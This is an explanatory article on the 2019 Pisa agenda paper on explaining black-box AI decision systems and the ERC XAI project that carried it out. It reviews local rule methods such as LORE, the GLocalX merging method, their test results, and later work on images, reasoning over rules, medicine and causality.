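# "Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems": the 2019 agenda paper of the ERC XAI project and how it was carried out

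## What did the 2019 paper propose, and why?

Explainable AI is the field of computer science that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to the people who build the systems, rely on them or are affected by their decisions. In early 2019, six researchers from Pisa set out a plan for the field at AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence. *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2019) proposed first explaining many single decisions, each with a logical rule, and then merging the rules into an account of the whole system. Fosca Giannotti, one of the six, won a grant from the European Research Council (ERC) to carry out this plan.

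Her project description in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, begins with a wealthy friend who asked his bank for a credit card for a holiday. The bank offered him very little credit, and the teller could not tell him why. He took the question up to the executives and learned that an algorithm had lowered his credit score. A long investigation revealed that the reason was the bad credit of his house's former owner.

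The bank's scoring system was a black box, a decision model whose workings are either hidden from the observer or visible but not understandable to people. A simple formula is a black box if a company keeps it secret. So is a neural network whose millions of numbers can be inspected but not understood, even by the data scientist who built it. The friend wanted a local explanation, an account of why the model gave one particular case its outcome. The bank had reason to want a global explanation, an account of how the model decides across all cases, since a model that penalises one customer for a stranger's debts probably penalises others too.

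### Origins of the proposal

The paper is an agenda and contains no experiments of its own. It appeared in AAAI's Blue Sky track. According to Wright (2019), in *Blue Sky Ideas Conference Track at AAAI-19*, the track was meant to present visions that could move researchers towards new problems, applications or methods. Seven months earlier, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) had made the same proposal in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, a preprint three times as long. The preprint had a seventh author, Luca Pappalardo, and included a sketch of a merging algorithm and a small trial of it. The conference paper condenses the preprint and gives more space to causal explanation.

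The group's interest in rules goes back to 2008, when Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini began working on discrimination-aware data mining, which searches records of past decisions for rules that put protected groups at a disadvantage. The preprint gives an example. Suppose a retailer's system follows the rule "postcode c, so no free delivery", and public statistics show that postcode c is a minority neighbourhood. Together these imply a new rule, "minority neighbourhood, so no free delivery", which nobody wrote and which the retailer may not know about. In the friend's trouble with his bank, an address also stands in for something else.

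Most of the paper's vocabulary comes from *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018), a literature survey by the same six people. The survey defines fidelity, for instance, as the degree to which a readable model imitates the black box, measured in practice as the share of cases on which the two give the same outcome. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares a model's outcomes with the truth. A faithful imitation of a bad model repeats its mistakes, which is useful to an auditor looking for them.

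The ERC awarded Giannotti 2.5 million euros for five years, according to *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*, an announcement by ISTI-CNR, the institute of Italy's National Research Council that hosted the work. The University of Pisa lists the award as grant no. 834756, with Pedreschi in charge of the university's part. The objective in CORDIS repeats the paper almost item by item, from the rule language to the case studies in health and fraud detection. ISTI-CNR's *Science and technology for the eXplanation of AI decision making* adds models from statistical physics that would capture how the data behind particular deep-learning models arise. Giannotti applied under the ERC's 2018 call, so the application and the paper must have been developed at about the same time, and one can read the paper as a short public version of the application.

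### Two problems and four requirements

"Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems" divides the task of explanation by who has to do it. In explanation by design (XbD), a data scientist who holds the training records and has full control over the model must deliver an explanation along with it. The explanation serves as a check before release, alongside the usual accuracy tests, and can be given to the people who will use the model. The data scientist may train a deep network or any other opaque model, as long as an explanation comes with it. This differs from the same authors' survey, which had used "design" to mean building an interpretable model, one that people can read directly.

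Black box explanation (BBX) is the harder problem, and the one outsiders face. An auditor examines a model that others built, without knowing its training data or internals, and can observe only its decisions. Pedreschi and colleagues assume that the auditor can submit queries to the system, or that people who have received decisions will contribute their records. The preprint discussed more openly what happens when these assumptions weaken. The auditor may have only a fixed sample of decisions, and the system may use features that the auditor does not know about. The friend's case involved such an unknown feature, though the bank itself had the full list. Someone who sent the bank a thousand invented applications, varying income, age and savings, would never have found the cause unless the address happened to vary too, and even then would have seen only that some addresses score badly.

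For both problems, the paper proposes a method that meets four requirements. It should be model-agnostic, using only the black box's inputs and outputs, so that it works for any kind of model. It should be logic-based, so that people with different expertise can follow an explanation and reason from it. It should also be both local and global, and have high fidelity.

"Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems" claims that no method available in 2018 met all four, and gives different reasons for global and local methods. Global methods train a surrogate, a simple, readable model that imitates the black box, usually a decision tree or a set of rules. Most of these worked only for one type of model, such as neural networks or support vector machines. Rule-based surrogates also tended to be either too crude to be accurate or too long to read. Local methods explain one case at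 a time. LIME, the best known, fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around a case, while Anchors and the group's own method, LORE, produce rules. All three work with any type of model, but their explanations of single cases don't combine into an explanation of the whole system.

This claim was too strong. Two earlier methods that the paper does not cite came close to meeting the requirements. Lakkaraju (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, presented a model-agnostic method that learns a small number of compact rule sets for the whole model, optimised jointly for fidelity and readability. Puri, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *MAGIX*, even built global rules from local explanations. They used LIME to find the conditions that mattered in individual cases, then combined these into if-then rules with a genetic algorithm (a search procedure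 that recombines and mutates candidate solutions). On four public datasets, ten to twenty such rules gave the same outcome as a random forest (a vote among hundreds of decision trees) for 89 to 97 per cent of test cases.

These datasets were small and fairly easy, and the numbers drop on harder data. On data from a marketing platform, one of the rules that Puri and colleagues report agreed with the model in only 51 per cent of the cases it covered. MAGIX also didn't offer counterfactual rules, which show what would have changed a decision. These rules have the opposite outcome and differ as little as possible from the rule that applied. A gap therefore remained in 2018, but it was narrower than the authors suggested.

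### Three assumptions and two steps

The proposal rests on three assumptions, which the authors label H1 to H3.

Under H1, explanations should take a form close to the language of reasoning, which for the authors is logic. The basic unit is the decision rule, a statement that a certain outcome follows if the features meet certain conditions. In one of the preprint's examples, the bank refuses credit if the checking balance is below 0 and the savings balance is below 100. Richer rules can relate features to one another, for instance by limiting the sum of two balances. They fit a complicated model better, but they are harder to read and, beyond a certain point, much harder for a computer to reason with.

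H2 concerns the decision boundary, the line in the space of all possible cases where the model's outcome changes. This boundary may be arbitrarily complex over the whole dataset, but near any particular case there is "a high chance that the decision boundary is clear and simple", so a readable explanation can approximate it there.

Under H3, similar cases are likely to have similar explanations, which can probably be combined into slightly more general ones. The preprint had a stronger version, in which combining them would yield a global explanation of the black box.

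Let *b* be the black box and *x* a case to which *b* gives the outcome *y′* = *b*(*x*). The local step generates many cases near *x*, has *b* label them, and uses the labels to derive an explanation *e*(*x*, *y′*), with a counterfactual if possible. The local-to-global step starts with the collection of all these local explanations, which is itself a global explanation, though far too long. It then repeatedly merges similar explanations, seeking the best balance of simplicity and fidelity. The same procedure works for BBX, but only if the auditor can query the black box without limit.

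### Does the argument for H2 and H3 hold?

The paper defends H2 and H3 with one short argument. If every case in the training set had a complex boundary around it, or if any two cases had very different explanations, the model would probably be overfitting, meaning that it had memorised its training data and would fail on new cases. But the task was to explain a good model, which does not overfit, so H2 and H3 should hold.

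The conclusion does not follow. If complexity around *every* case implies overfitting, then a model that does not overfit has a simple boundary around *some* cases. H2 makes a much stronger claim, that the boundary is very likely to be simple around each case anyone might ask about. A credit model could behave erratically for one applicant in ten, lose at most ten percentage points of accuracy as a result, and still count as a good model. The argument for H3 has the same flaw, but it concerns pairs of cases rather than single ones.

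Even the first premise is less secure than it looks. Test accuracy depends on the outcomes at real data points, whereas a local explanation depends on the shape of the boundary around those points, among synthetic neighbours that may not resemble any real person. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee a reliable boundary, and Guidotti and colleagues give evidence of this in their own survey. They report that image classifiers which perform very well will change their answer after an alteration too small for a person to see. They also report that standard networks can fit purely random labels, so the usual account of overfitting does not explain why the same networks generalise well from real ones.

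Measurements of actual boundaries partly support H2. Near natural images, according to *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), the boundary is flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. Other researchers have found highly curved regions, and *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) calls the overall picture mixed. The strongest evidence against the overfitting argument comes from *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026), which found that how a network is trained affects the distance and curvature of its boundary significantly more than its test accuracy does. If so, good performance does not show that the boundary is locally simple. All three studies concern neural networks, mostly for images, and H2 may hold better for the tables of bank or hospital records that the Pisa group had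 in mind.

Local explanations are least steady for cases close to the decision boundary, such as an applicant whom the bank narrowly refused and who has an obvious interest in knowing why. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) compared LIME's explanations for sampled cases with its explanations at the nearest point on the boundary. It found that the explanation at the boundary was more uncertain in 94 per cent of cases. The problem lies partly with LIME itself. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) traced LIME's failures on a toy dataset to its sampling, which let the overall shape of the boundary obscure its local shape. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaced the single linear model with a piecewise one and sampled more carefully, which cut the error of local surrogates by 32 per cent on average. Whether a boundary is "simple" in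 the sense of H2 therefore depends on the surrogate, since a short list of rules may fit a boundary that a straight line cannot.

The local step can be better defended without any claim about overfitting. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) points out that a surrogate of a given size can match the black box in a small region at least as well as one of the same size can match it everywhere, however complex the decision boundary is. The drawback is that each explanation covers fewer cases, so broader coverage depends entirely on the merging step, and therefore on H3.

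Tests have supported H3 less well. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), LIME and SHAP (another widely used method that scores each feature's contribution) gave stable explanations for a linear model, but for a small neural network their explanations varied significantly between close neighbours. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proved that several explanation methods give similar explanations for similar cases where the model is likely to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the input produce only small changes in the output. So H3 is true of some models and some regions of their inputs, and the user has to find out which.

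Merging rules adds the risk that the new rule will cover cases the original rules did not, as one of the preprint's examples inadvertently shows. One rule refuses credit if the credit balance is at most 200 and the checking balance is at most 300; a second swaps the two limits. The preprint generalises them into a single rule with limits *a* and 500 − *a*, for any *a* between 200 and 300. An applicant with 250 in both accounts meets the new rule's conditions when *a* = 250, but meets neither of the original rules. The black box may indeed refuse her credit, but the two local explanations don't show that it would, and only another query to the black box can settle the question.

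It is best to measure how far H2 and H3 hold case by case. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this with query access alone. Its method looks for the largest box around a case within which the case's explanation keeps a required level of fidelity with high probability. A large box means that the explanation can be reused for neighbouring cases, while a tiny one means that it may not hold even for very similar cases. The XAI project itself kept the assumption but stopped describing it as a matter of chance. Its last periodic report, CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, which covers the period to September 2025, says the "core intuition" of its rule-based methods is that boundaries are complex globally and simple locally.

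### The rest of the agenda

The two steps were to be the core of a larger programme, whose most ambitious item was causal explanation. Machine-learning models pick up statistical associations and rely on new cases coming from the same source as the old ones. Causal models would also support "what if" questions when circumstances change. Pedreschi and colleagues suggest using causal inference both to enrich the explanations and to choose which queries to put to the black box. They do not distinguish between what causes a person's score and what affects whether that person will pay. In the story of the house, the former owner's debts caused the friend's low score, in the sense that a different address would have raised it, but did not make him any less likely to pay his bills. An explanation can correctly identify the cause of a score without addressing whether that cause affects the likelihood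 of payment.

A second item was reasoning over rules. A list of several hundred rules is little help to someone who wants to know why a bank rejects applicants from a certain group, so the authors call for a layer of logic that turns such questions into queries on the global explanation, and for visual interfaces to present the answers. The method would also have to handle scores and rankings as well as yes-or-no decisions, and text and images as well as tables. For images, the preprint suggests that other software first name the objects in a picture so that rules can refer to them. The authors concede that this explains one black box with others, but consider it acceptable where people already understand or trust the simpler ones.

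The remaining items were practical. An open platform would let researchers compare methods on shared data, let ordinary users judge whether explanations made sense to them, and collect records of automated decisions from the people who had received them. Case studies would test the approach on a system that predicts diagnoses from patients' health records, and in tax fraud and car insurance. An ethical and legal framework would be used to assess whether the explanations help realise the right to explanation that the authors find in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whether industry can use them, and whether they reveal discrimination against groups that no law yet protects.

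## How are single decisions explained and then merged into one account?

The Pisa group published its method for explaining single decisions a month before the preprint of its agenda paper appeared. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, LORE, which explains a decision by fitting a small decision tree to the black box's behaviour around one case. The preprint gave only a first sketch of how to merge these explanations, and the full method, GLocalX, followed in 2021.

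### From a case to a rule

Giannotti (2023), in *The social dimensions of human-centered AI*, illustrates LORE with a 22-year-old clerk on an income of 800 whose loan application a model has refused. To explain the refusal, LORE uses a genetic algorithm to create similar cases, some that the model refuses and some that it accepts. LORE does not use the training data to create them.

The algorithm starts from 500 copies of the clerk's record. In each of ten generations it selects the records with the highest scores, swaps values between some of them and replaces other values with random ones. Let *b* be the black box, *x* the clerk's record and *d*(*x*, *z*) the distance between *x* and another record *z*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of *z* is

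*I*[*b*(*z*) = *b*(*x*)] + (1 − *d*(*x*, *z*)) − *I*[*z* = *x*],

where *I* equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The first term rewards records with the same outcome as the clerk's, the second rewards closeness, and the third penalises exact copies. A separate run, also from 500 copies, rewards the opposite outcome instead. Together the two runs produce about 1,000 neighbours, roughly half on each side of the decision boundary and most of them close to it.

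LORE then trains a decision tree on these neighbours, using the outcomes the black box gave them. The clerk's path through the tree, from the root to a leaf, becomes the decision rule: refuse if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900.

To find counterfactual rules, LORE goes through every path that ends in the opposite outcome and counts the conditions that the clerk fails. In Guidotti and colleagues' version of the example, four paths lead to a loan. He fails only one condition on two of them, where he would need either an income above 900 or a different job. On the other two, he would have to be over 25 and also either change his job or earn more than 1,500. LORE keeps only the paths with the fewest failed conditions. It can also turn a counterfactual rule into a concrete case by moving the failed value just past its limit, here to an income slightly above 900.

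All these rules describe the tree, so an income of 901 would get the clerk his loan only if the tree matches the black box at that point.

### One customer, three explanations

In their preprint, Pedreschi and colleagues compare LORE with LIME and Anchors on one person from the German credit dataset, a standard set of 1,000 bank customers rated as good or bad risks. The black box had given this person outcome 0, and the three methods explained that outcome as follows.

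- LIME produced a list of features with weights. Loan duration had a weight of 0.11, meaning that a longer loan would have lowered the model's score for outcome 0 by 0.11 on average.
- Anchors produced one rule: outcome 0 if the credit history is "critical account" and the loan runs for at most 18 months. It searches for conditions that keep the outcome the same in at least 95 per cent of nearby cases, whatever the other features are.
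- LORE produced a rule with four conditions: outcome 0 if the amount is at most 836, the customer owns a home, there are no other debtors and the credit history is "critical account". It added two counterfactual rules, under which the outcome becomes 1 if the amount exceeds 836 or if the credit history is "all paid back".

LORE's explanation is the most useful to someone who wants a different outcome, because it includes specific changes that would lead to one. Guidotti and colleagues also consider it easier to understand than LIME's weights, but they left testing this on people to future work.

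In this example, loan duration appears in the explanations from LIME and Anchors but not in LORE's, so the three methods give partly different reasons for the same decision. The original LORE paper also prints the example with the inequality reversed, so that amounts *above* 836 lead to outcome 0. At least one version must be a misprint, but both look equally plausible, and a customer who relied on the wrong one would change the loan amount in the wrong direction.

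### How well LORE did in its own tests

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on the German credit data and two larger datasets, Adult and COMPAS. Adult contains demographic records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers more than 10,000 American defendants whom a commercial program had scored for their risk of reoffending. The researchers trained a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine on 80 per cent of each dataset, then explained the models' decisions on the remaining 20 per cent.

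The most basic check is whether the local tree gives the explained case the same outcome as the black box, which it did for 96 per cent of cases. LORE passed this check more often than LIME in six of the nine combinations of dataset and model, although the researchers let LIME use whichever number of features, from two to ten, worked best. LORE's lead was clearest for random forests. On COMPAS, for example, it passed for 94 per cent of cases and LIME for 83 per cent. LIME did better for the neural network on Adult, with nearly 100 per cent against LORE's 92.

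The paper also reports an average fidelity of 0.993, but this is weaker evidence because Guidotti and colleagues measured it on the same artificial neighbours they had used to train the trees.

The counterfactuals were much less reliable. When the researchers built concrete cases from the counterfactual rules and submitted them to the black box, the outcome changed only 59 per cent of the time on average. Simpler ways of choosing neighbours did worse, at 35 to 50 per cent, so the genetic algorithm helped. But at that rate, about four in ten people who made exactly the changes LORE suggested would get the same outcome again.

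LORE's explanations also vary by chance, because each run generates different neighbours. The researchers explained each case ten times and measured how consistently the rules used the same features, with 1 meaning complete agreement. LORE was more consistent than Anchors for every combination of dataset and model, but the margin ranged from large to negligible. For support vector machines, LORE scored 0.82 against Anchors' 0.32 on German credit, and 0.71 against 0.70 on COMPAS.

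*Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models* (Guidotti and colleagues, 2024) presents a revised version that addresses both weaknesses. The method generates five neighbourhoods instead of one, fits a tree to each and merges the five trees, so the result depends less on chance. Users can specify features that cannot change, such as age or sex, and the method discards counterfactual rules that would require changing them. It also runs each concrete counterfactual case through the black box and withholds the case if the outcome stays the same. However, the rule behind a withheld case remains in the explanation, so a reader may still see a rule whose threshold can be met without changing the outcome.

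The same paper includes a more demanding test on artificial black boxes for which the researchers knew the correct explanations. The revised LORE identified the right features more accurately than its competitors when the data had up to 16 features. With more features, it did about as well as LIME and SHAP on rule-based models and slightly worse on linear ones. The improvements made it slow, with each explanation taking more than five minutes on average.

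### The first attempt at merging

To merge local explanations, Pedreschi and colleagues proposed a form of hierarchical clustering. It requires a distance between explanations, from 0 for identical to 1 for disjoint, and a merge function that turns two explanations into a more general one covering both. The algorithm finds the two closest explanations, replaces them with their merged version and repeats until only one is left. These merges form a tree, with the local explanations as leaves and a very general explanation at the root.

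The tree has too many leaves for them to be much use as a global explanation, and its root is too crude. The algorithm therefore cuts the tree at each level in turn and scores the quality of the resulting set of rules. The score rises with fidelity and falls with the number and size of the rules. The set with the highest score becomes the global explanation.

The preprint reports a small trial of this scheme on the COMPAS data, with a random forest as the black box. Merging LORE's rules reduced them from about 600 to about 50. The researchers describe the merged rules' fidelity as "comparable" to that of the unmerged rules and of a decision tree trained on the whole dataset, but they give no figures, so readers can't tell how much fidelity was lost, if any.

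### How GLocalX merges rules

In *GLocalX*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) developed the sketch into a working method, with support from Giannotti's ERC grant. GLocalX still merges the most similar explanations first, but it evaluates each merge as it is made, whereas the preprint's algorithm built the whole tree before choosing where to cut.

GLocalX starts with one local rule per explained case and treats each as a separate set of rules. It measures how similar two sets are by the Jaccard similarity of their coverage, which is the number of records that both sets cover divided by the number that at least one of them covers. Two rules that look different can therefore count as similar if they cover the same records.

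To merge two sets of rules, GLocalX goes through a random batch of 128 records and finds the rules that apply to each. If the rules have the same outcome, it generalises them with an operator called join, which combines the ranges of features that both rules mention and drops features that only one mentions. If the rules have opposite outcomes, an operator called cut narrows the rule with lower fidelity to reduce the overlap and leaves the other unchanged.

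GLocalX then decides whether to keep the merge using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score that balances a model's fit to the data against its complexity. Setzu and colleagues measure fit by fidelity and complexity by average rule length. A lower BIC is better, and GLocalX accepts the merge if the merged set's BIC is no higher than that of the two original sets put together. Otherwise it tries the next most similar pair, and it stops when no pair passes.

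A final filter keeps only the rules with the highest fidelity for each outcome, up to a number the user chooses. If several of the remaining rules apply to a new case, the most accurate one determines its outcome. If none applies, the case gets the majority outcome.

The following illustrations are only partly adapted from the paper because the published examples of merging and cutting are inconsistent with each other. In one, a join drops a condition that both rules share, contrary to the definition.

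If one rule covers applicants 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another covers applicants 3, 4 and 5, they share two of the five applicants, so their similarity is 2/5. Joining two other rules, "age at least 50 and clerk: deny" and "age at least 40: deny", gives "age at least 40: deny". The age ranges combine, and the job condition disappears because only one rule has it.

This join is harmless because it produces a rule that already existed. But suppose the rule for people aged 40 or over had also required an amount above 5k. The join would then drop the conditions on job and amount, again leaving "age at least 40: deny". That rule covers a 45-year-old manager who asks for 2k, although neither original rule did.

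A cut can have the opposite effect. Suppose "age at least 25, amount at least 10k: deny" has higher fidelity than "age at least 20, amount over 8k: accept". The two rules conflict only for people aged 25 or over who ask for 10k or more. But GLocalX cuts each feature separately, which leaves the accept rule with ages 20 to 25 and amounts from 8k to 10k. Before the cut, only the accept rule covered a 22-year-old who asks for 12k. Now neither rule covers her. An exact subtraction would have kept her covered, but it would have required two accept rules instead of one.

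Both operators therefore make the explanation shorter but less exact. The BIC test guards against such errors, but it can detect them only if the batch contains people like the manager or the 22-year-old.

### How well the merged rules did

Setzu and colleagues tested GLocalX on Adult, COMPAS, German credit and a confidential dataset on tax fraud from the Italian Ministry of Economics. They explained eight black boxes in all, with a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine for each of the first two datasets and a random forest for each of the others. They split each dataset into three parts, one to train the black box, one to supply the local explanations and one to test the result. The local rules came from the version of LORE that Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues published in a 2019 journal article, *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*.

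The alternatives were a full decision tree, a tree pruned to a depth of four, and CPAR, an established algorithm that learns rules directly from data. All three learned from the black box's outcomes. Another baseline pooled all the local rules without merging them. The table gives the results for the COMPAS random forest, along with averages over the eight black boxes from Setzu's talk, *GLocalX and the Local to Global explanation paradigm*.

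| Method | Fidelity, COMPAS random forest | Rules | Average fidelity, eight black boxes | Average rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | 0.870 | 6 | 0.851 | 8.5 |
| Pruned tree | 0.886 | 30 | 0.855 | 29.1 |
| CPAR | 0.908 | 53 | 0.866 | 91.6 |
| Full tree | 0.906 | 452 | 0.875 | 1,037 |
| Pooled local rules | 0.658 | 1,515 | 0.768 | 2,660 |

GLocalX used far fewer rules than any alternative, and it had higher fidelity than the pooled rules for all eight black boxes. Combining accurate local explanations evidently does not produce an accurate global one unless the conflicts between them are resolved. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from merging, though, because Setzu and colleagues did not filter the pooled rules. In a separate experiment on the COMPAS random forest, a filter removed the lowest-scoring three quarters of the merged rules and left 27, so merging alone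 must have reduced the 1,515 rules to roughly a hundred.

The results do not show that merging gives higher fidelity than learning a small tree directly. GLocalX had higher fidelity than the pruned tree for four black boxes and lower fidelity for the other four, mostly by small margins. On German credit, where the test set had only 89 people, the difference was about one person. GLocalX used less than a third as many rules, but its rules were longer, averaging 4.3 conditions against the tree's 2.6. The researchers did not test a tree cut down to six or eight rules, so it is unknown whether merging produces better short explanations than direct learning.

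A short list is not always easy to read either. Setzu and colleagues print six rules for the COMPAS random forest, and three of them are special cases of others with the same outcome. Some rules with opposite outcomes overlap, so a reader needs to know which is more accurate, which the list does not show. The outcomes also appear to be swapped. One rule predicts that men under 45 with four or more earlier offences will *not* reoffend, but in the accompanying statistics the predicted reoffenders average almost ten earlier offences.

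Two further experiments matter to outside auditors. In the first, GLocalX received the local rules with artificial records, drawn from an estimate of the data's distribution, instead of real ones. Its average fidelity fell by less than two percentage points, to 0.835. In the second, it received only 1 to 80 per cent of the local rules, and fidelity again changed little.

The second result is useful because local explanations require many queries to the black box. With its standard settings, the original LORE can make about 11,000 queries for one explanation, or almost 17 million for the 1,515 COMPAS rules. Producing explanations on this scale depends heavily on Pedreschi and colleagues' assumption that queries are unlimited. Working from a sample of explanations would reduce the number of queries considerably.

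Setzu and colleagues also suggest that the merged rules could replace the black box altogether, but their evidence for this is weak. Measured against the true outcomes, GLocalX was less accurate than both the pruned tree and CPAR on all four datasets. On COMPAS it averaged 73 per cent, against 87 for the pruned tree and 79 for CPAR. The exact figures are doubtful, since the paper's tables give different accuracies for the black boxes on COMPAS, 55 to 61 per cent in one and an average of 67 in another. But the ranking gives no reason to prefer GLocalX to a small tree for making decisions.

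## How much of the rest of the programme was carried out?

Giannotti's project ended in September 2025. According to its final report in CORDIS, it produced about 150 publications, and 14 doctoral students wrote theses on its topics. A separate list in CORDIS includes about 75 of the publications but omits some of the last papers, so the project may have worked on a topic even if no paper on the list covers it.

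The table compares the plans of 2019 with these records and with the papers themselves.

| Planned in 2019 | Delivered by September 2025 | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text and other data | ABELE for images, LASTS for time series, a method for text | Yes, mostly with examples in place of rules |
| Scores and rankings | No paper on the topic in the CORDIS list | No evidence |
| Reasoning over rules | REASONX, which works on decision trees | Partly |
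| Answers in readable form | MAINLE, which puts rules into plain language | Yes, with a small user study |
| Causal explanations | Two papers | Barely |
| Platform for comparing methods | XAI-Lib and the "watchdog" platform | Yes |
| Collecting people's decision records | Nothing on record | No evidence |
| Medical cases | Doctor XAI, skin lesions, a study of health professionals | Yes |
| Tax fraud and car insurance | Tax data in the GLocalX tests, a paper on crash prediction | Partly |

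The project also took on work that was not planned in the 2019 paper, including algorithms for training interpretable models and studies of the privacy risks that explanations create.

### Images and time series

LORE depends on features that people can read, such as age or income, but a single pixel means nothing on its own. The group dropped the preprint's idea of first naming the objects in a picture. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti and colleagues, 2020) presented ABELE, which applies LORE's procedure to a compressed version of the image.

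ABELE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers and can rebuild an image from such a list. ABELE generates many lists similar to the one for the image being explained, has the black box classify the images rebuilt from them, and trains a decision tree on the results. The tree shows which lists lead to the same classification and which lead to a different one. ABELE turns some of each kind back into images, called exemplars and counter-exemplars, and adds a map of the areas that count for or against the original classification.

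The method uses the rules internally but shows the user pictures, because the numbers in the list have no readable meaning. This clearly departs from H1, the assumption that explanations should take the form of logic. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) applied ABELE to skin lesions. ABELE's exemplars are synthetic, so a doctor compares the patient's lesion with lesions that no patient has had, and only the map indicates which visible differences matter.

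LASTS treats time series in the same way, according to CORDIS. It searches a compressed space for cases that keep or change the outcome, then converts them back into series that a person can inspect.

### Asking questions of a model

REASONX, first presented in *Reason to explain* (2023), comes closest to the planned layer for questioning rules. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes an extended version.

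REASONX starts from a decision tree, which may be the model itself or a surrogate for a black box. It translates each path through the tree into linear inequalities. The user adds further inequalities, and a solver finds the cases that satisfy all of them. Someone looking for a counterfactual can require, for instance, that age does not fall and that birthplace stays the same. The user can also leave features open, for example by fixing only an applicant's age to ask about all applicants of that age.

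In one demonstration, State and colleagues simulated retraining a model by splitting the Adult income data in half and training a small decision tree on each half. They then looked for changes that would move the same person into the high-income class under each tree. A capital gain just above 5,095.5 was enough for the first tree, but the second required more than 5,119. Someone who acted on the first explanation and reached 5,100 would miss the new threshold. REASONX can return only the changes that work for both versions.

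State and colleagues also provide evidence on H2, the assumption that decision boundaries are simple near individual cases. On five datasets, they compared surrogate trees at most three levels deep, trained either globally or around single cases. The local trees had higher fidelity on four datasets, with the largest gap on South German Credit (95 per cent against 77). On the fifth, Give Me Some Credit, the global tree had higher fidelity (98 per cent against 87). However, the local trees yielded a counterfactual rule for only 65 per cent of cases on South German Credit, which State and colleagues attribute to neighbourhoods too narrow to reach the decision boundary.

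REASONX cannot use the rules produced by GLocalX, the project's own merging method. It accepts a set of rules in place of a tree only if exactly one rule applies to each possible case. GLocalX's merged rules overlap, and some cases fall under none of them. A user who wants to query a global explanation therefore has to train a global surrogate tree, the approach that local-first explanation was supposed to improve on.

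State and colleagues built their interface for machine-learning developers, who write the constraints in code. *MAINLE* (Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for people who aren't machine-learning developers. A language model first collects the details of the case from the user. LORE then produces a tree and rules, a second language model puts these into words, and a third simplifies the text and answers follow-up questions.

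Serafim and colleagues asked 25 people, with varying knowledge of machine learning, to rate the text before and after simplification on a scale from 1 to 5. Simplicity rose from 2.8 to 4.4, avoidance of jargon from 3.1 to 4.0 and conciseness from 3.0 to 3.9. Completeness fell from 3.4 to 3.1. The study measured opinions about the text, not whether readers could predict the model's behaviour, and it left the effect of simplification on fidelity to future work.

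The last component is designed to replace thresholds such as "greater than 0.5" with words such as "high", which removes the detail that makes a counterfactual rule useful. In a published sample conversation about classifying a flower, the user asks what would happen if one measurement were low. The system replies that the class could change to either of the other two, depending on the remaining values, but gives no threshold. A loan applicant told only that his income should be "higher" would not know whether he needed another 100 euros or another 10,000. The last component also receives no information about the original model, so it treats the surrogate tree as the model itself. Serafim and colleagues advise against using such a system where safety is critical.

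### Medical cases and the people who use explanations

Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi presented Doctor XAI in 2020. It explains predictions made from patients' health records, one of the test cases planned in 2019. A patient's history is a sequence of events, and changing it at random would produce implausible histories. According to CORDIS, Doctor XAI therefore uses a medical ontology, a graph of how medical concepts are related, to generate similar histories.

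Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, then examined how explanations affect the people who receive them. CORDIS puts the number of participating health professionals at more than 200. The study used a judge-advisor design, in which a person makes an estimate, receives advice and may then revise the estimate. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

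(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Participants gave the system's advice more weight when it came with an explanation. The weight is how far a participant moved towards the advice, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a nurse first puts a patient's risk at 40 per cent, the system advises 80 and she settles on 60, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5.

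Explanations thus changed what professionals did, which most tests of explanation methods do not measure. But the weight of advice rises just as much when someone moves towards a wrong answer. The final report's stated aim is "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can and cannot do. To show that explanations produce calibrated trust, researchers would have to find that people given explanations follow good advice more and bad advice less.

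### Causal explanations

The project produced little of its planned work on causal explanations. GLocalX still left them to future work in 2021. CORDIS lists two project papers with causality in their titles, both from the project's last years.

Cinquini and Guidotti (2024), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, changed how LIME creates artificial neighbours. LIME varies features independently, so it may query the black box about people who could hardly exist, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years of work experience. Their version generates neighbours that respect causal relationships among features. This resembles the 2019 idea of using causal inference to choose queries, but the output is still a list of weights, not the causal rules that Pedreschi and colleagues had in mind. Beretta and Cinquini (2023), in *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*,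 argue that advice on how to reverse a decision should account for how long changes take to have an effect.

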